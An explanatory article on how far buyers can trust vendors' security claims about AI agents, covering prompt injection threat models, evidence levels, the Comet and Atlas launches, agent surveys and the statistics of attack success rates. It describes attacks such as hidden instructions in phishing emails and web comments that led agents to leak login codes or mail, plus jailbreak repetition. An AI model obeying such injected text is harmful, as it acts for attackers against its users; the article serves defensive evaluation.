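# How credible are security claims about AI products before anyone has tried to break them?

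## What a security claim about an AI agent says

An AI agent is a product in which a language model uses tools to take actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending email. A security claim about an agent is a statement, usually from the company that sells it, about what an attacker cannot make the agent do. Most of these claims are about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user.

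In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. The user's request therefore sits in the same stream of text as whatever the tools fetch, including text written by strangers.

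### One inbox, one hostile email

Suppose a user asks an agent to check the inbox for anything urgent. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the new messages, including a marketing email written by an attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario based on this situation, in which the email instructs the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a plausible summary with no sign that an item is missing. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

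Criminals already send emails of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. Each message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as urgent. Attackers often hid the instructions in HTML comments, invisibly styled text, encoded strings or zero-width characters. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a false priority item changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda sells protection against such email and did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its account shows that attackers are trying this but not how often they succeed.

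Attackers can also reach an agent through a web page. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes attacks that replace the user's task, such as making the agent sign in to the user's bank and wire money, from attacks that keep the task but skew its outcome. It counts a review of $2,000 headphones as an attack if the review tells the model to ignore the user's budget and buy them, but not if it only lies about the headphones, because the lie would deceive a human shopper too.

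Text in an email can work as a command because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. In an older attack, SQL injection, the attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models may never get an equivalent fix. Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to give the user's words priority, but these measures only lower the odds of a successful attack. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

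How much harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. An agent that can only read mail can still give its user a false summary. If it can also send mail, an attacker may get it to forward private messages. NIST describes an attack in which the agent sends the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm. An agent that runs code may run the attacker's code. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that because browsing agents navigate pages and select tools, hostile content can trigger actions and expose private information as well as bias an answer.

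### Jailbreaks, safeguards and enforced limits

Vendors often report on prompt injection and jailbreaks together. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden, such as giving dangerous instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. Good results on one are weak evidence about the other. A model may refuse every request for a poison recipe and still follow an outsider's instruction to mark the wrong email as read, since users ask it to mark emails as read every day.

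Sources use different terms. NIST calls attacks through content "indirect prompt injection" and attacks through the user's own input "direct prompt injection", and some US government researchers use the term "agent hijacking". Here, "prompt injection" always means an attack by an outsider through content that the agent reads.

Safeguards are protections that a developer adds around a model, such as classifiers (smaller models that label text as harmless or suspect) that screen its inputs or block its actions. They help, but NIST warns that attackers can fool these classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. An enforced limit is a restriction imposed by ordinary software, such as a blocked network connection or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment in which the agent runs). It holds whatever the model outputs. If the mail tool has no send function,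 nothing written in an email can make the agent send one. David C wants designers to rely more on enforced limits and less on keeping hostile text away from the model.

### The worst input an opponent can find

A security claim about an AI agent is about the worst input an opponent can find, while a performance claim is about typical inputs. A vendor can measure performance by taking a sample, but sampling is a poor way to find the worst input. If an agent sorts 98 emails in 100 correctly in a sample, a customer can expect about that rate on similar mail, but an opponent may still find an email that defeats it.

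*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of machine learning systems, gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Such a rare failure hardly matters for everyday performance, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and one who finds the bad input can send it to every customer.

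The difference between average performance and worst-case robustness can also be written mathematically. Let f(x) be the system's output on input x, y the correct output, and L the size of the error. Average performance is then E[L(f(x), y)], the expected error over ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues define worst-case robustness as E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is over every altered input x′ that the attacker could produce. Testers can estimate the average well from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. They usually cannot compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by attacking as hard as they can, and the worst error they find may be much smaller than the true maximum. Much of the research on image classifiers limited x′ to small changes in the pixels, but an attacker writing an email can use any text, so testers have far more possible inputs to search.

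Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. A failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that the attacker was skilled, tried hard and had good information about the target.

No product withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a security claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and can spend. Carlini and colleagues also include what the attacker wants. They argue that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The usual attacker in prompt injection, as in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), is remote and controls part of what the tools retrieve, but cannot edit the user's request or the developer's standing instructions.

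Threat models also differ in ways that change what a claim covers. In the scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues, attackers controlled a fixed part of a single source. They saw the whole conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. However, the agent took only one turn, so attackers could not influence it over several exchanges. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* treats website owners as trusted, on the ground that attacking their own visitors would damage their reputation. A defence that meets this standard may protect against a hostile review on an honest shop's site, but it need not stop attacks by a dishonest shop. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack from outside the threat model does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence has limited use in practice.

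Security engineers have long held that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which its owners can change, has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say testers should assume that the attacker knows the inner workings of the defence, and the defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A filter that catches injected instructions only as long as nobody knows which phrases it looks for does not meet this standard, because anyone with an account can work out the phrases by sending it text and watching what passes.

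Real attackers often know much less than this, so Dziemian and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Knowing less also slows attackers down. David C notes that they will probably have to refine an attack, and that failed tool calls may give them away in the meantime. The delay helps the vendor, but a security claim that depends on it no longer holds once someone works out the design.

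### Four levels of evidence

The weakest claims are those that nobody has tested by attacking the product. The vendor describes the design, perhaps with a list of safeguards, and asks the customer to accept the reasoning. That reasoning may still be good, especially where security depends on an enforced limit.

A stronger claim rests on a fixed test, in which the vendor runs a set list of attacks and does not change them in response to the defence. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attack and how many tries the testers allowed. Nasr and colleagues found that researchers now commonly test defences on lists of known prompts that had worked against some earlier model. Such lists are easy to run, but their attacks are older than the defence. They leave out adaptive attacks, which the attacker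 designs or adjusts against the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues thought that tests without adaptive attacks were necessary but of "very limited utility". Nasr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

In a commissioned test, the vendor chooses and pays an outside firm to attack the product. The firm acts as a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. NIST's official US glossary entry, *red team*, emphasizes the group's authority to imitate a real adversary. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, a red team can adapt. But the vendor may decide how long the team works, which parts of the product it may attack and how much of the result customers get to read. NIST cautions that even good evaluations may underestimate how vulnerable a system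 is to attackers with more time, resources or luck, and new attacks can make the findings out of date.

The best evidence comes from open-ended attacks by people who are free to adapt and to publish. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets, so tests have to keep changing too. In the competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They could watch how the agent responded and revise an attack before submitting it for judging. Every model was successfully attacked at least once.

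That contest falls just short of the top level because several developers of the tested models sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, the agents worked in simulated settings, and the organisers published only a small part of the successful attacks. Independent researchers are less constrained. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

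The ranking is rough, because a vendor's own red team that adapts its attacks for months may well find more than an outside firm can in a week. Even then, customers have only the vendor's word for the result, so the defence is still self-assessed, meaning that the only evidence for it comes from those who built or sell it. A product reaches the top level only once someone competent has attacked it and been free to report what happened, so being on sale is not enough.

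"Untested" here covers both products that nobody has attacked and products that have faced only attacks that could not adapt. A product is therefore untested even if its vendor has run thousands of attacks from a list. A perfect score on that list doesn't show how the product would respond to an opponent who studies the defence and writes an email that is not on the list.

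## How vendors make security claims, and what they leave out

Vendors of AI agents make five main kinds of security claim. They describe a design, display a compliance badge, report a test result, compare themselves with rivals, or warn that the product is not fully secure. Many vendors make several of these claims on one page. A buyer can judge a claim by asking what an outsider could find that would prove it false. If the answer is nothing, the claim gives the buyer very little to rely on.

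### Five kinds of claim

Claims about design can be too general to check. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing teams, describes its AI as "built on a foundation of security, privacy, and compliance". If a researcher got a HubSpot agent to leak customer records, HubSpot could still reply that the foundation was sound and the fault lay elsewhere. HubSpot also mentions encryption, which is easier to check but does little against prompt injection, because an attacker who hijacks an agent gets the data through an account that is allowed to read it.

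OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the launch post for a web browser with a built-in agent, makes a more precise design claim. It says that the agent cannot run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer. A single file downloaded by the agent would have proved this false. OpenAI also promised that the agent would pause on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" to make sure the user was watching. That is harder to test without the list of sites, since OpenAI could say that any site where the agent failed to pause was not on it.

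Compliance badges are often vaguer than they look. HubSpot's *Breeze Assistant* page lists three documents as both "security controls" and "security frameworks". One is NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and the other two are a list of common risks and a checklist from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. None of these documents can block an attack. HubSpot does not say there whether its staff read them, tested the assistant against each item, or had an outsider check the work. The badges would be false only if HubSpot had not used the documents at all. A certificate such as SOC 2 at least requires an audit, though the auditor examines the company more than the agent.

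Test results look more solid because they come with a number. Perplexity, the AI search company that makes the Comet browser, built a detector called BrowseSafe to catch hidden instructions in web pages, along with a benchmark to test it on. According to *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents*, a version of the detector reached an F1 score of about 0.91. The F1 score combines two rates:

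F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P (precision) is the share of flagged pages that contain an attack, and R (recall) is the share of attack pages that the detector flags. If both are 0.91, the detector misses 9 attack pages in 100. But a detector that raises no false alarms and misses about one attack in six gets the same F1 score, as does one that catches every attack but is wrong in about one in six of its alarms. A customer who sees only the F1 score cannot tell how many attacks get through. Another team could refute the claim by running the same benchmark and getting a lower score. Customers would care more if an attacker beat the detector with a page unlike those in the benchmark, but that would not refute the claim.

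Some vendors report how much testing they did but not what it found. In its launch post for Atlas, OpenAI mentioned "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" but not how many attacks had worked. Only evidence that OpenAI spent less time could disprove the claim about hours. The hours show that the company took the problem seriously, but a red team could spend as many hours whether most of its attacks worked or failed.

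Vendors who claim to be more secure than their rivals seldom back the claim with a comparative test. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib disclosed a flaw in Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. Both worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and they ended the post by describing Brave's commitment to "industry-leading privacy and security protections". Checking this would require running the same attacks on Brave and its main rivals, but the post specifies neither the rivals nor a measure. Brave also had no finished browsing agent to compare, because it was still developing one. The demonstration is good evidence about Comet, but it does not show that Brave's agent would have done better.

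The fifth kind of claim, the disclaimer, is the most candid and the hardest to prove wrong. OpenAI warned Atlas users that "our safeguards will not stop every attack that emerges", which would be false only if the defence were perfect. The warning was useful because it came with advice, such as using the agent while logged out of websites and watching what it does. But it would be equally true of a product that fails once in a million attacks and one that fails in half of them.

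### Two browser launches

Perplexity released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025. It advertised Comet for "everything that can be delegated, from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries", according to the *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a survey of agents by academic researchers. A day later, *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’* (Johnivan, 2025) described Comet as built on "a foundation of privacy", a claim as hard to check as HubSpot's foundation of security.

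Perplexity already had much better evidence than this. Before the launch, it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser's assistant. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that the testers found in an April 2025 audit, which could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Perplexity's security lead said that the work helped the company close these gaps before launch. But Trail of Bits published its report only in February 2026, seven months after the release, so early customers had no public account of the test.

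On 25 July 2025, 16 days after the launch, Brave reported the flaw that Chaikin and Sahib later described. A comment on Reddit could make Comet hand over the user's email address and a one-time login code, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave published the details a week later, then added that further testing showed the flaw was still not fully fixed. Brave has a commercial interest in a competitor's failures, but its report was specific and Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability.

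CyberInsider reported that Guardio Labs also got Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop and to click a link in a phishing email. The security company LayerX got Comet to send data from connected services, including Gmail messages and calendar invitations, to an outside server. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) relays LayerX's account that the attack evaded Perplexity's checks. On 22 October 2025, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry" in a post quoted by PPC Land.

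OpenAI had launched Atlas the day before, with more open warnings. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the long-term goal was for users to trust the agent like their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend", as Fortune (2025) reported. This is an aim that no test on launch day could have contradicted, though a hurried reader could take it for a description of the product. In the same statement, which Willison quotes at greater length, Stuckey called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" and predicted that attackers would spend significant time and resources on it.

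Researchers soon demonstrated prompt injection against the Atlas agent, and The Register reproduced a test with hidden instructions, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *OpenAI’s Atlas Browser Faces Early Security Tests as Company Fast-Tracks Updates*. The best-documented later finding came from OpenAI's internal automated red team, which found a new class of prompt injection attacks, according to the company's post about hardening Atlas. OpenAI wrote that it had responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. Nolan (2025) reported in December that OpenAI now considered some methods of attacking AI browsers likely to persist.

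None of this contradicted OpenAI's launch post, which had warned that some attacks would work. OpenAI's claims held up better than the early description of Comet mainly because OpenAI had worded them more carefully. That does not show that Atlas was safer than Comet, since the researchers did not test both browsers with the same attacks under the same conditions.

OpenAI has since retired Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) gave the closing date as 9 August 2026 and reported that OpenAI would move the agent's browsing abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app. The promise that the agent could not reach other apps on the computer was made about the browser, so users of the desktop app have to find out whether it still applies.

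### What the public documents of 30 agents contain

Two launches may not be typical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 automated business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources such as websites, manuals and papers. They tried some products to see how the interfaces worked, but they did not attack any or run benchmarks. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

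Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's risks and how it tested them. Developers were somewhat more likely to publish evidence of what their products could do, and reported capability benchmarks for nine agents.

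"Safety" in the Index covers more than attacks. The tests of ChatGPT Agent, for instance, also covered hallucinations, fairness and help with dangerous weapons. An agent's published safety results could therefore include little about prompt injection, and fewer than five agents may have public evidence on that threat. The researchers found documented defences against prompt injection for seven agents, but a defence can be documented without being tested.

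Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent as a whole and left out features of the underlying model. This makes the record look emptier, because many vendors build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish their own tests. But it is the right choice for judging an agent, because a model's test results cannot show what happens once another company connects it to an inbox, gives it a memory and lets it send messages without asking. The researchers warn that buyers who rely on documents about the model alone may be falsely reassured.

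HubSpot's Breeze agents show how a vendor can report a security test without giving readers anything to check. Breeze lets businesses set up agents that work with their customer records. According to the Index, it uses a protective layer called PurpleLlama and underwent penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, by a firm called PacketLabs. Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or the results. The statement that Breeze was tested would be true whether the testers spent weeks trying to hijack the agents with hostile emails or examined only the login page and the servers, and whether they found nothing or a serious flaw.

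Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* states that PacketLabs found low overall risk but that prompt injection was "not fully remediated". It cites the Index for the second finding in one place and HubSpot's descriptions of its models in another. But the Index paper says that HubSpot provides no results. If Adversa AI is right, PacketLabs found the weakness that a buyer would most want to know about. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct without PacketLabs' report.

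### One hundred agents and the 17% figure

Adversa AI's profile of Breeze is part of a larger project, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), which scored 100 agents in the second quarter of 2026. It rated how easily an attacker could compromise each agent, how much damage would follow and how good its defences were. The defence score gives up to three points each for screening inputs, isolating the software the agent runs, controlling its actions, screening outputs, and monitoring. Public evidence supported only 17% of the credit the agents received for defences.

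Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reported that figure as the share with "independent verification". In the same article, Neelou explained that the term means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. It is easy to misread as meaning that somebody had tested those defences, but the project scores agents by reading this evidence, without attacking them. It accepts published research, code that anyone can inspect, and documented compliance.

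Compliance documents are a weak basis for trusting a defence, by the project's own account. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's scores on the four parts of defence other than monitoring. If some of the 17% comes from compliance documents, the share of defences that anyone has publicly shown to stop an attack must be lower. However, vendors may have good private evidence for some of the remaining 83%.

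All three of the project's lead authors list Adversa AI, a security vendor, among their affiliations, and the report sits on the company's web domain. Adversa AI stands to gain if buyers conclude that most agents lack proven defences. The project nonetheless describes itself as independent and vendor-neutral, and Help Net Security called its authors independent researchers. Other contributors came from organisations including NIST, OWASP and Cisco, and the scoring rules are public, so readers can check how the team arrived at a score. They may find mistakes, such as the Breeze profile giving the overall score as 4.01 in one place and 2.93 in another.

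The Index counts agents and the AI Risk Quadrant counts credit for individual defences, but both surveys found that vendors publish little evidence about how well their agents are protected. Adversa AI's commercial interest is unlikely to explain the whole finding, because the Index researchers are mostly at universities and their funding came from a research programme.

### Why vendors make claims they have not tested

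Buyers cannot tell how secure a product is by using it. If two vendors promise strong protection but only one has paid people to attack its product for months, the two products look the same in a demonstration. The vendor that paid for testing has higher costs and may struggle to charge more.

Buyers can also pay for protection that does not work. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. A worried head of security hires a specialist firm, which runs an automated attack tool on the company's AI systems and quickly makes them misbehave. The firm then offers a guardrail, a model that screens inputs and outputs, and claims that it catches almost every attack. The demonstration shows that the company's systems are vulnerable, but it does not show that the guardrail would fix the problem. Schulhoff writes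 that some sellers promise to catch 99% of attacks, usually based on a fixed test. He sells courses and red-teaming services, so he gains when buyers distrust guardrails, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on published defences support his point about fixed tests.

A search for attacks has no natural end, so a vendor has to stop at some point and launch. Trail of Bits demonstrated its attacks on Comet in April 2025 and Perplexity released the browser in early July, which left at most about three months for repairs. OpenAI spent thousands of hours attacking its agent before Atlas came out, and its automated red team still found a new class of attacks afterwards. More time before launch would probably have turned up more problems. Vendors also usually write their launch statements before outsiders have had much chance to try the product.

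Tests also tend to be bad for a vendor's publicity. Suppose a vendor already describes its agent as built with strong protections. If a red team finds nothing, the vendor can add a sentence about the test to an already reassuring page. If the team finds a way to steal a user's email, the vendor may have to delay the launch, pay for repairs or admit the flaw to customers. A vendor that never runs the test can keep the original wording without knowing that it is wrong.

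Publishing a test can hurt a vendor even after it has fixed the problems. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* lists the four techniques from the pre-launch audit among its evidence on Comet's vulnerability to attack, although Perplexity said it had fixed those flaws before releasing the browser. A rival that had never commissioned an audit would have had no such entry, so a buyer who counts published flaws will tend to favour the vendor whose product has been tested least. Neelou and colleagues warn that heavily examined agents can look more vulnerable than the rest, and advise buyers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked closely.

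These incentives discourage vendors from publishing results more than from testing. Private testing lets a vendor fix flaws before an attacker exploits them, and both Perplexity and OpenAI tested before launch. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents also had a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and some of these programmes paid for reports. But a vendor gets most of the benefit of a private test without publishing the results, so it has little reason to publish them unless customers ask.

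### Missing documents do not prove missing tests

The Index entry for Comet gives "None found" for third-party testing, although Trail of Bits had tested the browser eight months before the Index's cutoff date. The entry was accurate because the firm had not yet published anything. Staufer and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method may also miss internal evaluations, use "None found" when they could not find public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. The AI Agent Index website omits this distinction in its summary of the findings, which states that 23 of the 30 agents "have no third-party testing".

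Vendors can have good reasons for keeping results private. A detailed report on an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and a report on a fixed one might still show them where to look next. Business customers can often see more than the public can. Neelou said that the AI Risk Quadrant imitates the way enterprises normally choose a vendor, but it leaves out the confidential documents that vendors may supply. Some of the 83% of defence credit without public evidence may therefore be supported by documents that a large customer could read after signing a confidentiality agreement.

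The vendors' silence towards the Index researchers is also hard to interpret. Companies had four weeks to point out any good test results, and most offered nothing of substance. They may have had no good results to show, or they may have been too busy to answer an email from academics.

A confidential test report helps only the customers who can read it. If HubSpot shows PacketLabs' report to prospective customers in confidence, those customers can learn whether the testers attacked the agents with hidden instructions and, if so, what happened. A small business that signs up through the website knows only that a test took place.

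## What a test result can and cannot show

A vendor's test report usually includes an attack success rate. That rate depends on which scenarios and attacks the testers chose, how many tries they allowed, how they set up the product and what they counted as a successful attack. Two teams that make these choices differently can get very different rates for the same product.

### One test, four rates

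A vendor can truthfully publish several different attack success rates for the same product. Suppose its testers write 20 scenarios for an email agent, each with a hostile email in the inbox, and run each scenario 10 times, for 200 attempts. The agent obeys the hostile email in 12 attempts (6%), spread over four scenarios (20%). In 80 attempts the agent finishes its task without opening the hostile email, and leaving those out raises the rate to 12 in 120, or 10%. The testers then switch on the product's safeguards and repeat all 200 attempts, and the agent obeys the hostile email in two of them, or 1%.

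The choice of scenarios can distort the attack success rate before anyone runs an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. No provider's rules could reasonably be read as forbidding this, yet a model that answered was counted as unsafe. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Including harmless requests raises the rate. A vendor testing for prompt injection could lower it by using only hostile emails with outrageous instructions, such as deleting the whole inbox, and leaving out subtler ones, such as marking one message as read.

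The attacks matter as much as the scenarios. If the invented vendor copied its hostile emails from a public list, it may also have trained the agent to ignore those emails. Testers who rewrote each email after it failed would probably have found more than 12 successful attacks.

Testers can also raise the success rate by trying each scenario more often. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their own method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it complied. They generated only one response per request with the rival method. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show which method is better.

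The product's setup includes its safeguards, which may lower the attack success rate but make the product less useful. An email agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero. Buyers therefore also need to know how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, resisted attacks on coding agents slightly less well than its predecessor when both had safeguards. It argued that the new model struck a better balance between robustness and false alarms.

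Finally, someone or something has to judge whether each attack worked, and judges make mistakes. Let a be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that testers should expect to measure is then:

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

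The problem is worse when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of attacks succeed and that the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 2% of failures as successes. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. A program that checks whether the agent sent an email should make fewer such mistakes than a language model that reads a transcript, but it can detect only the outcomes its author thought of. A program that checks only for outgoing mail will miss an agent that leaves an urgent message out of its summary.

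### What zero successes can prove

If a vendor runs 100 attacks and all of them fail, the result limits how high the true success rate is likely to be, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the chance that any one attack succeeds. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

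(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 attacks would all fail less than one time in 20. For n attacks without a success, the bound is about 3/n, so the vendor would need about 3,000 such attacks to bring it down to 0.1%.

This works only if the attacks are independent. If the vendor sent 10 different emails 10 times each, it also made 100 attempts, but it learned much less. In the extreme case, where the agent treats the same email the same way every time, the vendor has only 10 observations, and the upper bound is about 26%. A language model's responses vary from run to run, so repeats add some information, but a new scenario usually adds more.

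Even with 100 different emails, the 3% bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Emails written to get past the defence could succeed much more often.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

A low success rate per try can still mean that a persistent attacker usually gets in. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

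1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack had a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A vendor could therefore report either 1% or 63% for the same product, depending on whether it measures success per try or within 100 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be. They sent the 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study, undisguised, to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each request, using a setting that makes the model's output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same undisguised requests with one response each, and 88% for their best jailbreak. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but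 repetition alone seems to have worked almost as well as the best jailbreak.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. An average of 1% could also mean that the attack works every time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. An attacker stuck in one of those 99 could keep trying forever without success. A real attacker may also do better than the formula by learning from failed tries, or worse if the vendor notices them and blocks the account.

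Some attackers need only one try per target because they can attack many targets at once. As Anthropic points out, one hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the AI agents reading those inboxes obey it 1% of the time, it will hijack ten of them on average.

### How much a passed test should change a buyer's mind

A passed test is good evidence of security only if weak products rarely pass it. Suppose a buyer is choosing among 100 agents, 10 with robust defences and 90 with weak ones (the numbers are invented). Every vendor claims that its agent is robust, so the claim doesn't help the buyer tell them apart, and each agent still has a 10% chance of being robust.

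Now suppose all 100 agents take a fixed test, which 90% of the robust ones and 70% of the weak ones pass. Then 9 robust and 63 weak agents pass, so an agent that passed has a 9 in 72 chance of being robust, or 12.5%. If they take an adaptive test instead, which 90% of the robust agents but only 10% of the weak ones pass, 9 of each kind pass and the chance rises to 50%.

| What the buyer knows | Robust agents (of 10) | Weak agents (of 90) | Chance that the agent is robust |
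|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor claims robustness | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The agent passed the fixed test | 9 | 63 | 12.5% |
| The agent passed the adaptive test | 9 | 9 | 50% |

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that an agent is robust by the ratio of the robust agents' pass rate to the weak agents' pass rate. The odds start at 1 to 9. Passing the fixed test multiplies them by 90/70, which raises them only to 1 to 7, while passing the adaptive test multiplies them by 90/10, which makes them even. Robust agents do equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from how many weak agents each test catches. The 70% is invented, but weak defences do often pass fixed tests, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed them.

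A buyer who starts out pessimistic should still have doubts after one good result. Passing a second adaptive test would raise the chance that the security claim is true from 50% to 90%, if that test were independent of the first. A second run by the same team with the same methods would raise it much less.

Vendors can also weaken the evidence by choosing what to publish. If each vendor quietly commissions up to three independent adaptive tests and publishes only a pass, nearly all the robust agents will have a published pass, but so will about 24 of the 90 weak ones. The chance that an agent with a published pass is robust falls from 50% to about 29%.

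### Anthropic's figures for two models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results on prompt injection, so readers can see how much an attack success rate depends on the choices behind it. For Anthropic's system card on Claude Opus 4.8, professional red-teamers searched for attacks on a browser agent, and the company assembled 129 web scenarios with 10 tries in each. It counted only attacks that the model had viewed, and a program checked whether each one had worked.

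When the model wrote out its reasoning before acting (extended thinking), 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the scenarios. With the safeguards Anthropic used in its products, those figures fell to 0.5% and 3.9%. With extended thinking off, 17.8% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with them.

Anthropic made the browser test harder because Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on the previous set of attacks. Anyone who had seen only that result would have thought the unprotected model almost immune. On an earlier version of the test, the company had reported 8.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Because the test has changed, the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not by itself show that security declined.

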